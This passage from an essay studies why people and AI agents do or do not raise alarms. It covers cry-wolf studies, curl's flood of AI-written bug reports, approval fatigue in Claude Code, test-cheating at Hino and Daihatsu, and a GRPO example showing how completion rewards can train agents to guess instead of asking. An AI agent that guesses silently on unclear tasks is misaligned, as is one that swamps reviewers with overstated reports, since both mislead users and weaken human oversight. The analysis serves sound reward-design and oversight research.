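Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or do anything else to protect themselves, but they didn't think they had more false alarms than people elsewhere. Almost two-thirds of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms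 in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10. It is hard to see how false alarms make people cynical if they don't notice them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. The researchers urged considerable caution in interpreting it.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also remember the false ones. But the average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and for about 30% of respondents, every warning in the previous five years had been false. With so few people from places with reliable warnings, the surveys could easily have missed the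 difference that Trainor and colleagues found in a national sample.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, a computer alerts the controller. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Centers with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers didn't act on, but there was no evidence that controllers ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reached the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities.

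An air traffic controller is already watching the aircraft and can check an alert almost at once, so not responding to a false alert is good judgment. This may not hold at every level of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been wrong only twice.

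Hospitals are the best-known setting where false alarms do cause people to neglect true ones, and Wickens and colleagues name health care as a field with this problem. The tendency of nurses and doctors to stop responding to monitors that sound too often is called alarm fatigue. One plausible reason for the difference is that a nurse who hears an alarm from another room has to walk there to check it, while a controller only has to look at the screen.

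The cry-wolf effect is therefore real in some places and weak or absent in others. But these studies provide little evidence about overload. A household gets a few tornado warnings a year and has time to respond to all of them, whether or not it believes them. The office with 1,000 reports a day has too many to handle, so it fails even if its staff continue to trust them.

### The flood of bug reports at curl

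Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has had both problems. A small team of volunteers and professionals, led by Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for finding real security flaws. People who submitted mistaken reports lost nothing, and AI models made it easy to write convincing ones. During 2025 the maintainers received more and more reports of flaws that didn't exist.

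According to LWN, Stenberg first tried several penalties. He added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In the end, curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026.

According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the junk reports had gone by April. About 15% to 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the AI flood. The change in incentives may have helped, but AI models had also become much better at finding bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that their reports were improving too, and it is unlikely that they had all just closed a bounty program.

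The reports were better, but maintainers got no relief because about twice as many arrived as in 2025, when the number was already more than double that of earlier years. Even at the improved rate, maintainers had to assess six or seven reports to find one vulnerability. In October 2026 they were getting about 10 new reports a day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly newsletter, *Daniel's week*.

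People often advise Stenberg to ignore the "slop". In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that the reports are now usually accurate, though much too long, and that a vulnerability is just as dangerous to users when an AI finds it. The project does limit each person to two open code proposals at a time, which rations the maintainers' attention without punishing anyone for a bad proposal.

In November an automated service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email, from a scan the project had requested. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and another was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

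Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing, but only five (11%) were the security problems they were reported as. Whether the other 36 count as false alarms depends on what the channel is for. A penalty for reports that were simply wrong would have applied to only four and left the maintainers with nearly all the work. A penalty for using the security channel to report an ordinary bug would have applied to 36. Stenberg raised a cruder sanction, writing that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

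Some people who receive warnings are already becoming less willing to respond. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, taught new team members that they owed a prompt answer to anyone who reported a vulnerability. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that this duty made sense when such reports contained rare expertise. Maintainers can now run an AI model themselves and get much the same mixture of real and imaginary problems. They are short of time to work out which problems are real, and an outsider's report uses up that time. A researcher who has found a serious flaw may have as much trouble getting an answer from maintainers who have deliberately stopped prioritizing reports as from maintainers worn out by false alarms.

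### People who approve what AI agents do

A person who supervises an AI agent can also get too many requests. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The harness sends these requests however uncertain or certain the model is about the action, so most are for harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

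The latest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which isn't necessarily careless, since perhaps 97% of the commands deserved approval. But many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. About half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

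Anthropic also tested directly whether people read the prompts. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers caught the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

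The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it is more striking that roughly five in six testers approved a dangerous command even before they had seen many prompts. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve". However, they had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions.

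People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code can also show the user a plan for the whole job before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan comes up once rather than dozens of times, and it concerns the overall strategy, which is where Anthropic has found that users most want to exercise judgment. People are therefore willing to supervise, but because permission prompts are almost always harmless, they learn that reading the next one is a waste of time.

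For an agent's designer, this is an argument for making interruptions rare, which doesn't necessarily require penalizing the agent for them. The automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. A developer could also subtract points in training for needless questions, which would be the closest equivalent of Takáts's fee.

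### Adding people who can answer

Opponents of penalties reply that if calls overwhelm the people who answer them, the organization should add more responders before it penalizes anyone for calling. Toyota, for example, keeps team leaders free to respond.

Adding readers is often the right answer, but it can take many of them. For the office that reads 100 reports a day to catch 15 of the 20 real cases without asking senders to be choosier, it would have to read 750 reports a day. If one person can read 10, that means 65 more readers to catch 13 more cases. That is five days of work per extra case, which is well worth it for a bomb plot but not for a minor accounting error. With 90 more readers instead of 65, the office would catch all 20 cases, including the five that choosier senders would not have reported.

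Curl has tried a version of this. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the key maintainers were close to their limit. He admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work. Valsorda is more skeptical about outside help because he thinks researchers without an established relationship of trust can't contribute much to sorting real problems from imaginary ones.

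Adding people to answer calls works at Toyota partly because the number of workers limits the number of calls. A plant with one leader for every five workers can estimate roughly how many calls to expect, and each worker has only one job to call about. AI removes that limit for bug reports, because strangers can prompt a model to look for flaws faster than a volunteer project can recruit maintainers.

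The reply is also weaker when one person supervises many agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he usually has three or four agent sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," he says. Many Toyota team leaders look after more people than that, but their main job is to respond to calls, and most calls take seconds.

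Suppose each of four agents asks a question every ten minutes, and the engineer needs two and a half minutes to recall what that agent was doing and give a sensible answer. Answering questions then takes all of the engineer's time. If each agent passes work to five subagents, and only the subagents ask questions, at the same rate, an hour's questions would take five hours to answer. The company could hire four more engineers to keep up, but it would lose much of what it hoped to save by using agents.

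Extra people may not know the answers to an agent's questions. Any trained team leader can see that a part doesn't fit, but some of an agent's questions, as Anthropic points out, are about preferences or intentions that only the user can settle. While an automated check can stop a dangerous command without the user's help, neither it nor a second engineer can determine which of two reasonable designs the user had in mind.

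## Whether blame is what keeps people silent

Supporters and opponents of penalties both assume that penalties largely determine how often people raise an alarm. A third view is that most silence has other causes. People may expect that nobody will act on what they report, that they will have to fix the problem themselves, or that the boss won't want to hear about it, even if the boss has never suggested this. If so, a company could stop punishing false alarms and still get few reports.

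### Beliefs that nobody has tested

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The researchers then ran three more studies, including a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

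*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary, lists the five beliefs the paper concentrates on. People believe that the boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally. They also believe that nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss, and that speaking up damages a career.

The belief about careers is a fear of punishment, but some of the others are more about manners. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that reluctance is sometimes "not experienced as intense, discrete fear but rather as a sense of inappropriateness". A manager who has never reprimanded anyone may therefore still have a quiet team. Employees can hold these beliefs from their first day at work, whereas the hot stove effect requires at least one bad experience.

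The belief about solid data matters most for false alarms, because early warnings come before the data are solid. An employee who speaks up only with solid data has an alarm threshold close to 100%, even at a company that thanks people for false alarms.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government found something similar in early 2026, when it asked 125 departments to discuss why errors in their work kept causing problems. According to its *Results of Workplace Discussions* (2026), staff knew that they should promptly report even a suspected error, but they lost time worrying about whether their report would be detailed and accurate enough. Some also described superiors who didn't want anyone to cause trouble. The summary doesn't give the number of departments that had either problem.

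Detert and Edmondson found that the five beliefs improved their explanation of silence by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a result, but the improvement can still be small. The finding is therefore good evidence that untested beliefs contribute to silence, but it does not establish that they contribute more than blame. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a survey, because someone who kept quiet for another reason may later decide that speaking up would have been inappropriate.

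### Speaking up and holding back

Researchers on this subject use "voice" for how often employees volunteer ideas or concerns, and "silence" for how often they deliberately withhold them. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argue in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that the two are distinct, and a summary on Research Square describes them as virtually independent, so more of one need not mean less of the other.

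Suppose one engineer notices 15 problems in a year, reports ten and keeps quiet about five, while another notices only two and reports both. The first engineer has both more voice and more silence. A manager who counted reports would learn how much each engineer spoke up, but not how much either held back.

The two behaviors also seem to have different causes. Voice is more strongly related to perceived impact, the belief that one's opinion can change something, while silence is more strongly related to a lack of psychological safety. Sherf and colleagues explain this with a theory in which one mental system moves people toward rewards and another holds them back from threats. This is close to the earlier distinction between extinction, where people stop making calls that achieve nothing, and punishment, where they suppress calls that get them into trouble.

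The evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covered 162 papers, according to Psych Safety's research summary *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. A second study, published in the same paper as the meta-analysis, followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. It also tested whether speaking up might make employees feel influential, rather than the other way around. That makes it stronger than a single survey, but it was still observational, since the researchers didn't change how safe or influential employees felt.

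"More strongly" is also a comparison, and gives little information about the size of either effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silence had a correlation of −0.4 with psychological safety and −0.3 with perceived impact. Squaring these gives the share of the differences in silence that each could account for alone, 16% for safety and 9% for impact. Safety would be the stronger factor, but most of the differences between people would be unrelated to either.

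These findings only partly support the third view. They suggest that people volunteer fewer concerns when they think speaking up is futile, so a company that removed blame but ignored what it heard would still get few alarms. But they also suggest that fear is the likelier reason when people deliberately withhold a problem they know about, which is the more worrying kind of silence.

### "Whoever speaks up loses" at Hino

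Toyota made stopping the line a duty, but the cases of two companies in its group suggest that the right principles are not enough. One of them, the truck and bus maker Hino Motors, admitted in March 2022 that it had cheated on emissions and fuel economy tests required to sell its engines in Japan. Hino's special investigation committee (2022) interviewed 101 current and former staff and traced how this happened in its *Investigation Report (Summary Version)*.

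The fuel economy problem began in November 2005, when a technical adviser who had long led Hino's diesel development wanted one of its large engines to qualify for a tax incentive. Staff took the adviser's instructions as orders they had to fulfill, although every version of the engine missed the required fuel economy by 6.5% to 7.8%. A corrected calculation reduced the most promising version's shortfall to about 5%. By mid-December engineers had no prospect of closing the gap, but within days a senior managing director received a report that the engine would meet the target. The committee found no sign that anyone tried to improve the engine after that.

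The problem reached the engine-testing department in April 2006. Someone told its staff to "do something about it", and they adjusted the fuel meter until the engine passed.

The testers had little reason to think that reporting the problem would help. The committee concluded that their section heads, department heads and the responsible executive were little use to someone with a problem. Other departments barely understood the testers' work and left everything to them. Employees summed up Hino's culture as "whoever speaks up loses", because anyone who pointed out a problem would have to solve it. In its shorter *Outline of the Investigation Report* (2022), the committee added that other departments didn't help that person. According to an outline of its corrective order, Japan's transport ministry later told Hino to have staff solve problems together instead of leaving each person to cope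 alone.

So people at Hino who raised a problem were left to solve it. But the committee said only that this culture seemed related to the cheating, and it also found blame. It described a company in which people could not contradict their superiors, bullying came easily and psychological safety was low. *Toyota unit falsified emissions data from at least 2003, probe finds* (Lincoln Daily News, 2022) quotes a description of the company as one where "people are unable to say what they cannot do".

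The first act of cheating then created another reason for silence. When the next version of the engine also fell short in 2010, a tester knew it needed more work. But most people at Hino believed the previous version had met its target. The tester could not explain the problem without revealing how that version had passed, so the department adjusted the fuel meter again.

### "So what are you going to do?" at Daihatsu

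In 2023 an outside committee led by a former judge found 174 cases of cheating in certification tests at Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, beyond those Daihatsu had already announced. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), they affected 64 models. The oldest case dated from 1989, but cheating became more common from 2014, after Daihatsu began developing cars on much shorter schedules. The committee wrote in the summary of its report that, with rare exceptions, managers had neither ordered the cheating nor knowingly allowed it.

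Daihatsu's third-party committee (2023), in its full *Investigation Report*, thought that staff didn't tell their managers they needed more time mainly because it seemed futile. Managers knew little about the tests, and staff didn't expect them to solve anything. In one interview, an employee said that managers invited people to bring them any problem, but then answered, "And?" The managers wanted to know why it had gone wrong and whether the work would still be on time.

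One employee wrote in the committee's survey that people who said something couldn't be done had to prepare separate reports about it, on top of their routine work and without help. Another wrote that engineers who warned of a delay wanted time to work on the design, but instead had to explain why they were late, how they would catch up and what they would do in future. This employee could understand why someone in that position might be tempted to cheat.

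One case involved no apparent fear of a reprimand. In a 2014 test of how well a sports car protected pedestrians, the impact was faster than the rules allowed. The higher speed made the test harder to pass, so the examiners might well have accepted the result. The tester entered a false speed to avoid having to explain the difference.

Problems did sometimes reach the top. One employee wrote that senior managers and executives already knew about the shortage of time and staff, but their response was always "So what are you going to do?", which ruled out a longer schedule or more people from the start. In 2020 and 2021, two departments told Daihatsu's three most senior executives that development schedules had to be longer. The company added two weeks and settled for a partial fix. In these cases management knew about the problem but responded badly, which could easily make the next person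 keep quiet.

The company also had an internal hotline, which employees used 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023. The committee found a few messages about conditions that contributed to the cheating, but none about the cheating itself. In 2022 Daihatsu investigated about 40% of reports and asked the department where the problem had arisen to handle about 60% of those investigations, so only about one report in six was investigated by anyone outside that department. One employee expected an inquiry by the department to end in a cover-up or a hunt for the informant, which would make reporting both useless and risky. Someone eventually reported the cheating to an outside organization.

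Blame was present too. Employees described meetings at which colleagues turned on whoever had caused a problem. One employee thought that people had cheated more to avoid a reprimand for missing the schedule than to keep to it. The head of the committee summed up the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven", according to Daily Sabah. The committee considered Daihatsu's culture the most important underlying cause and listed harsh reprimands among that culture's main features.

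The survey can't show which mattered more, because its list of 15 possible causes of the cheating had no separate option for blame, futility or extra work. The response rate was 98.5%, compared with about 23% at Hino. Employees could choose more than one cause, and about 80% chose overly tight schedules, 70% pressure to meet announced dates, 57% a shortage of staff and 48% the company's culture. Everything known about blame, futility and extra work comes from interviews and written comments, and people who had cheated had some reason to emphasize how little choice they had. Neither committee compared these departments with similar ones that hadn't cheated.

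### How extra work differs from blame

In learning theory, extra work counts as punishment, just as a reprimand does, if it makes people less likely to speak up. No one has to be angry or think the person did anything wrong. A friendly manager can assign the extra work by saying, "Good catch, can you look into it?", and a rule against reprimands would not prevent this.

Extra work also falls on different alarms. A false alarm usually creates little of it, because there is nothing to fix. A warranted one may create weeks of it. Let W be the cost to the worker of dealing with a problem that turns out to be real. As before, F is the worker's penalty for a false alarm, L is the worker's loss from a miss, p is the probability that the problem is real, and q is the chance that a warranted call gets a useful response. The worker gains by speaking up if

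p × q × L > (1 − p) × F + p × W,

which gives a threshold of

p > F / (F + q × L − W),

as long as W is smaller than q × L. If W is larger, speaking up never pays, however certain the worker is.

The earlier worker, with F = 0.1 and L = 1, had a threshold of about 9% when help always came. If W is 0.8, that threshold rises to 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Abolishing the penalty for false alarms would reduce F to zero and make any suspicion worth reporting. But if help comes only half the time, the benefit of reporting a real problem falls to 0.5, which is less than the extra work of 0.8, so the worker keeps quiet whether F is 0.1 or zero.

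The comments from Daihatsu fit this last case. Employees who warned of a delay were usually right, and they expected more work and little help. Promising not to punish false alarms would have done almost nothing for them. Toyota's assembly lines avoid this deterrent because the team leader takes on the problem.

So the same company can also need different remedies in different departments. Managers have to behave differently where people fear a reprimand, but where people fear the work, the company has to assign someone to do it or drop something else. Daihatsu would have had to give up some of the speed it prided itself on.

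### Why reports are not a count of errors

The obvious way to test whether blame causes silence is to change the penalty and see whether people report more. Most studies of this kind count reports, and that count depends on how many problems there are, what share of them people notice, and what share of those they report.

Suppose nurses in one hospital unit make 100 drug errors a year, notice half of them and report 20% of the ones they notice, which gives 10 reports. Nurses in another unit make 60 errors, notice two-thirds of them and report 75% of those, which gives 30. The second unit is safer but has three times as many reports.

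Edmondson's 1996 study, in which better-led nursing units had higher recorded error rates, found signs of this in real hospitals. Medical researchers collected drug errors from patients' records and from nurses, and the rates ranged from roughly 2 to roughly 24 detected errors per 1,000 patient-days across the units. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with more errors detected in the more open units.

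Other explanations are still possible. A unit with sicker patients gives more drugs and has more chances to make a mistake. The open units may also have made more errors and talked about them because they had to.

The same uncertainty applies when a company stops punishing people and reports rise modestly, which could mean more honesty or more errors. An enormous rise within a year is more likely to reflect honesty, because the number of errors is unlikely to change that fast.

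### Denmark's law for air traffic controllers

Denmark had such a rise. Controllers there could face prosecution for a mistake, such as letting two aircraft pass too close together, so they had reason not to report one. In 2001 parliament passed a law that required controllers and pilots to report incidents but protected them from punishment for what they reported. The protection did not cover accidents, gross negligence or the use of drugs or alcohol. The authorities also had to keep the reports confidential, which kept them out of the newspapers.

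Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The danger in Danish airspace can't have grown sixtyfold, so controllers must have been reporting far more of what they saw. The Global Aviation Information Network, an international group of aviation organizations, published these figures in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

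The law brought several changes at once, so fear of punishment may not have been suppressing as many as 98% of reports. Besides making it safer to report, the law gave controllers a legal duty to do so and a possible penalty for keeping quiet. The company that ran air traffic control also set up a new system to investigate reports and tell controllers what it had learned, which gave them more reason to think that reporting was useful. The new system invited reports of minor events that nobody would have bothered to write up before, so the two counts may not cover the same kinds of events.

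Without a comparison country or a gradual introduction, we can't separate these effects. The Danish case shows that people who had reported almost nothing can start reporting very quickly. It supports the view that blame keeps people silent, but also the view that they stay silent because they think reporting is futile.

### Immunity for American pilots

In the United States, reporting came to depend on who received the reports. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

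In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program to collect such reports and offered limited immunity to the people who sent them. Pilots and controllers distrusted it because the agency reading their reports could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before passing anything on. NASA's program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports.

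A pilot who breaks a rule and sends a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but the FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. The immunity applies only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years.

The move to NASA suggests that a promise not to punish works only if people believe it. But the evidence is historical, not experimental. Both programs were new, the first lasted only about a year, and airlines and unions had helped design the second. The two million reports over half a century also reflect an enormous amount of flying.

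Immunity can also distort the count because it is most valuable to pilots who expect the FAA to find out anyway. In *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987), organizational researcher Michal Tamuz found that after the FAA installed software that detected when aircraft passed too close together, pilots became more likely to report the kinds of events it could catch. Some pilots therefore report more to protect themselves than to warn of a hazard, although NASA can learn just as much from their reports.

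### Auditors in open and blaming offices

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by changing only the climate. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio did this with working auditors in *Error Management in Audit Firms* (2014). Some auditors read about an office with an open climate, where people regarded errors as a normal part of work and a chance to learn, while others read about one with a blaming climate, where superiors didn't tolerate errors and punished whoever made them. They then read about an error in the files of a company the office was auditing. The researchers also varied the type of error and whether the auditor or a colleague had made it.

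Auditors who read about the open office were more willing to report the error. The descriptions were assigned at random, so this difference can't be due to more honest people choosing more open firms, and the number of errors was the same for everyone. This is the clearest evidence here that a blaming climate reduces reporting.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The auditors said what they would do in an imaginary office, where they had no real boss, deadline or bonus. Also, an open climate differs from a blaming one in more than punishment. People in an office that tries to learn from errors can also expect someone to use their reports, so the experiment may have changed perceived impact along with fear. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare an office that never punished people but ignored their reports with one that punished people but acted on their reports.

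### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

The opposite test would be a case where a penalty suddenly became harsher. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, gave a patient named Charlene Murphey a muscle-paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake and lost her job and later her nursing license. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation. At the trial, prosecutors used statements she had made to investigators.

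Criminal convictions of nurses for drug errors are very rare, and the American Nurses Association warned that the verdict set a dangerous precedent. If fear of blame is what keeps people silent, reporting should have fallen afterward, particularly for serious drug errors and in Tennessee.

The case's effect on reporting is hard to measure. A survey asking nurses whether it made them less willing to report would measure their intentions rather than their actual reporting, and in the weeks after the verdict their answers would also reflect anger. Counts of actual reports would be better, but comparing counts from before and after the conviction wouldn't isolate its effect. Nurses had known about the prosecution since Vaught's arrest in February 2019. The pandemic then changed the number of patients, the kinds of drugs they needed and the experience of the nurses on duty. By 2022 many hospitals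 were short of staff, and an overworked nurse may skip an incident form. The publicity could also have increased reports of near misses with the same kind of drug cabinet.

A more convincing study would compare changes in Tennessee with changes in similar states, and reports of drug errors with reports of events that nobody would expect to lead to prosecution, such as broken equipment. Researchers could also test whether reporting rose in Kentucky after it passed a law in 2024 that protects health workers from criminal charges for most unintentional errors. Until someone makes such comparisons, the Vaught case gives good reason to worry that convictions keep people silent, but it is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

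### Admitting an error and raising a false alarm

Denmark's law, the American immunity and the Vaught case all concern people who report their own mistakes. Unlike a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude, a worker who pulls a cord on suspicion doesn't know whether the problem is real and fears being wrong about it.

In the threshold rule, someone who reports a known error has a p of 1, so the expected penalty for a false alarm, (1 − p) × F, is zero for any F. Only the consequences of being right can deter this person, so the threat of losing a license belongs in W, along with the extra work. Immunity lowers W, so even perfect evidence that it increases reporting would not show what happens when an organization changes F.

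The evidence carries over in part. It suggests that people consider what will happen to them after they speak up, and there is little reason to think they stop doing so when they are unsure. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because someone who raises a false alarm usually risks annoying their boss, whereas Danish controllers had been risking prosecution.

The two penalties also filter out different information. Punishing confessions suppresses mostly true information, because people rarely confess to errors they didn't make. Penalizing unnecessary alarms suppresses some true information too, but it also discourages reports that would have wasted someone's time, which was the reason for charging banks a small fee for each report. Someone can therefore accept everything that happened in Denmark and still support such fees.

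Some of the other evidence is closer to the question. The auditors who found a colleague's error weren't confessing to anything, although the error was real. Tokyo's officials hesitated over errors they only suspected, because they worried about getting the details wrong. The psychologically safer teams in Edmondson's 1999 study asked for help more often, and a request for help can turn out to be unnecessary. But the officials' worry may have had nothing to do with penalties, and the teams differed in many ways besides how they treated unnecessary questions.

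A direct test would need to vary only the response to alarms that prove wrong. Researchers could adapt the auditor experiment by having staff flag an entry that turns out to be correct. In one office the senior auditor would thank them, and in another the senior auditor would complain about the wasted hour. Warranted alarms would bring the same help and the same amount of extra work in both offices. Staff would then review files containing both real errors and harmless oddities, and the researchers would count how many of each they flagged. If the complaint mainly reduced flags on harmless oddities, that would support penalizing false alarms. If it reduced both kinds about equally, the office would have saved some time but left more real errors unreported.

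## The argument that completion rewards teach agents silence

Training could make an AI agent less likely to ask for help, even though the agent doesn't risk losing a license or annoying a boss. The argument starts with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to measure agents. Most benchmarks check only the finished work. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real problem from a software project and then runs the project's tests on the model's fix.

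Suppose a coding problem doesn't say what the program should do with an empty file. One agent guesses correctly. A second asks, gets an answer and writes the same code. Both score 1. A third asks the same question on a benchmark where nobody can answer, stops there, and scores 0.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, object that such scoring gives a lucky guess the same credit as a checked answer, and that training doesn't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write more generally that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to a language model that expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification.

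A benchmark measures a model without changing it, so on its own it would only inflate the scores of agents that guess. Completion rewards score attempts in the same way, but they also change how the model behaves.

### How group-relative policy optimization works

The effect is easiest to see in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on math problems. The company DeepSeek later used it for its reasoning model R1, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

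Calculating an attempt's advantage requires an estimate of the expected score. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to make this estimate. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO has no second model and instead compares several attempts at the same task with one another.

The model first makes a group of attempts, 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*. A program or another model then scores each one. The advantage is the difference from the group's average, which GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

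advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep these changes small, one safeguard limits how far an update can push a token's probability, and another penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

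The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one attempt's advantage can rise only if others fall. A score of 0 therefore counts against an attempt if the others averaged above zero, and in its favor if they averaged below zero.

### Eight attempts at an underspecified task

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task whose instructions leave out something important. It guesses in six of them, and two of the guesses succeed. In the remaining two attempts, it stops to ask the user, nobody answers, and it scores 0.

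Two of the eight attempts score 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each attempt that asks a question gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or −0.58. A failed guess also gets −0.58, but a successful one gets +1.73, so the six guesses average +0.19. The update makes asking less likely and guessing, on the whole, more likely.

Asking a question carried no explicit penalty and earned the same score as a failed guess. But two lucky guesses raised the average above that score, which discouraged asking questions just as a reprimand would.

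This effect is stronger the more often guessing works. If all six guesses had succeeded, asking would have had an advantage of −1.73. Discouraging it would then be reasonable, because the task hardly needed a question. If no guess had succeeded, all eight attempts would have scored 0 and there would have been no update. The harmful cases lie between these two, as in the example, where guessing gives the user the wrong thing two times out of three and training still favors it.

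### The same task when someone answers

If someone instead answers the questions and both attempts that asked finish correctly, four of the eight attempts score 1. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5.

| Attempts | Score if nobody answers | Advantage | Score if someone answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 questions | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 successful guesses | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
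| 4 failed guesses | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Average of the 6 guesses | 0.33 | +0.19 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The reward still depends only on completion, and the agent's guesses are no worse than before, but training now makes asking more likely. The argument that completion rewards teach silence therefore depends on what happens after the agent asks a question.

More generally, asking becomes more likely if the attempts with a question score higher on average than the attempts without one. Let g be the chance that a guess succeeds, s the chance of success after a useful answer, and q, as before, the chance of getting such an answer. If an unanswered question ends the attempt, asking pays only when

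q × s > g.

In the example, s is 1 and g is one third, so the user has to answer more than a third of the questions. On real tasks the required share can be higher, because an answer doesn't guarantee success. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks with missing information. The agent solved 22.4% of them without clarification and 36.8% with the help of a model trained to ask good questions, compared with 41.6% when it had the full description from the start. At those rates, asking would raise the agent's expected reward only if it got answers on more than about 61% of tasks (22.4/36.8).

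If the agent can instead carry on after an unanswered question, it can still guess, so its chance of success when it asks is q × s + (1 − q) × g. This is never lower than g as long as answers help. When q is zero, asking and guessing earn the same completion reward, so any small disadvantage to asking, such as using up one of a limited number of steps, makes guessing the better choice. Workers whose calls go unanswered are in a similar position, since a moment's awkwardness is enough to stop them from calling.

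So a completion reward teaches agents to stay silent when asking ends the attempt, or when questions go unanswered and leave the agent worse off. The same reward encourages asking when someone gives useful answers.

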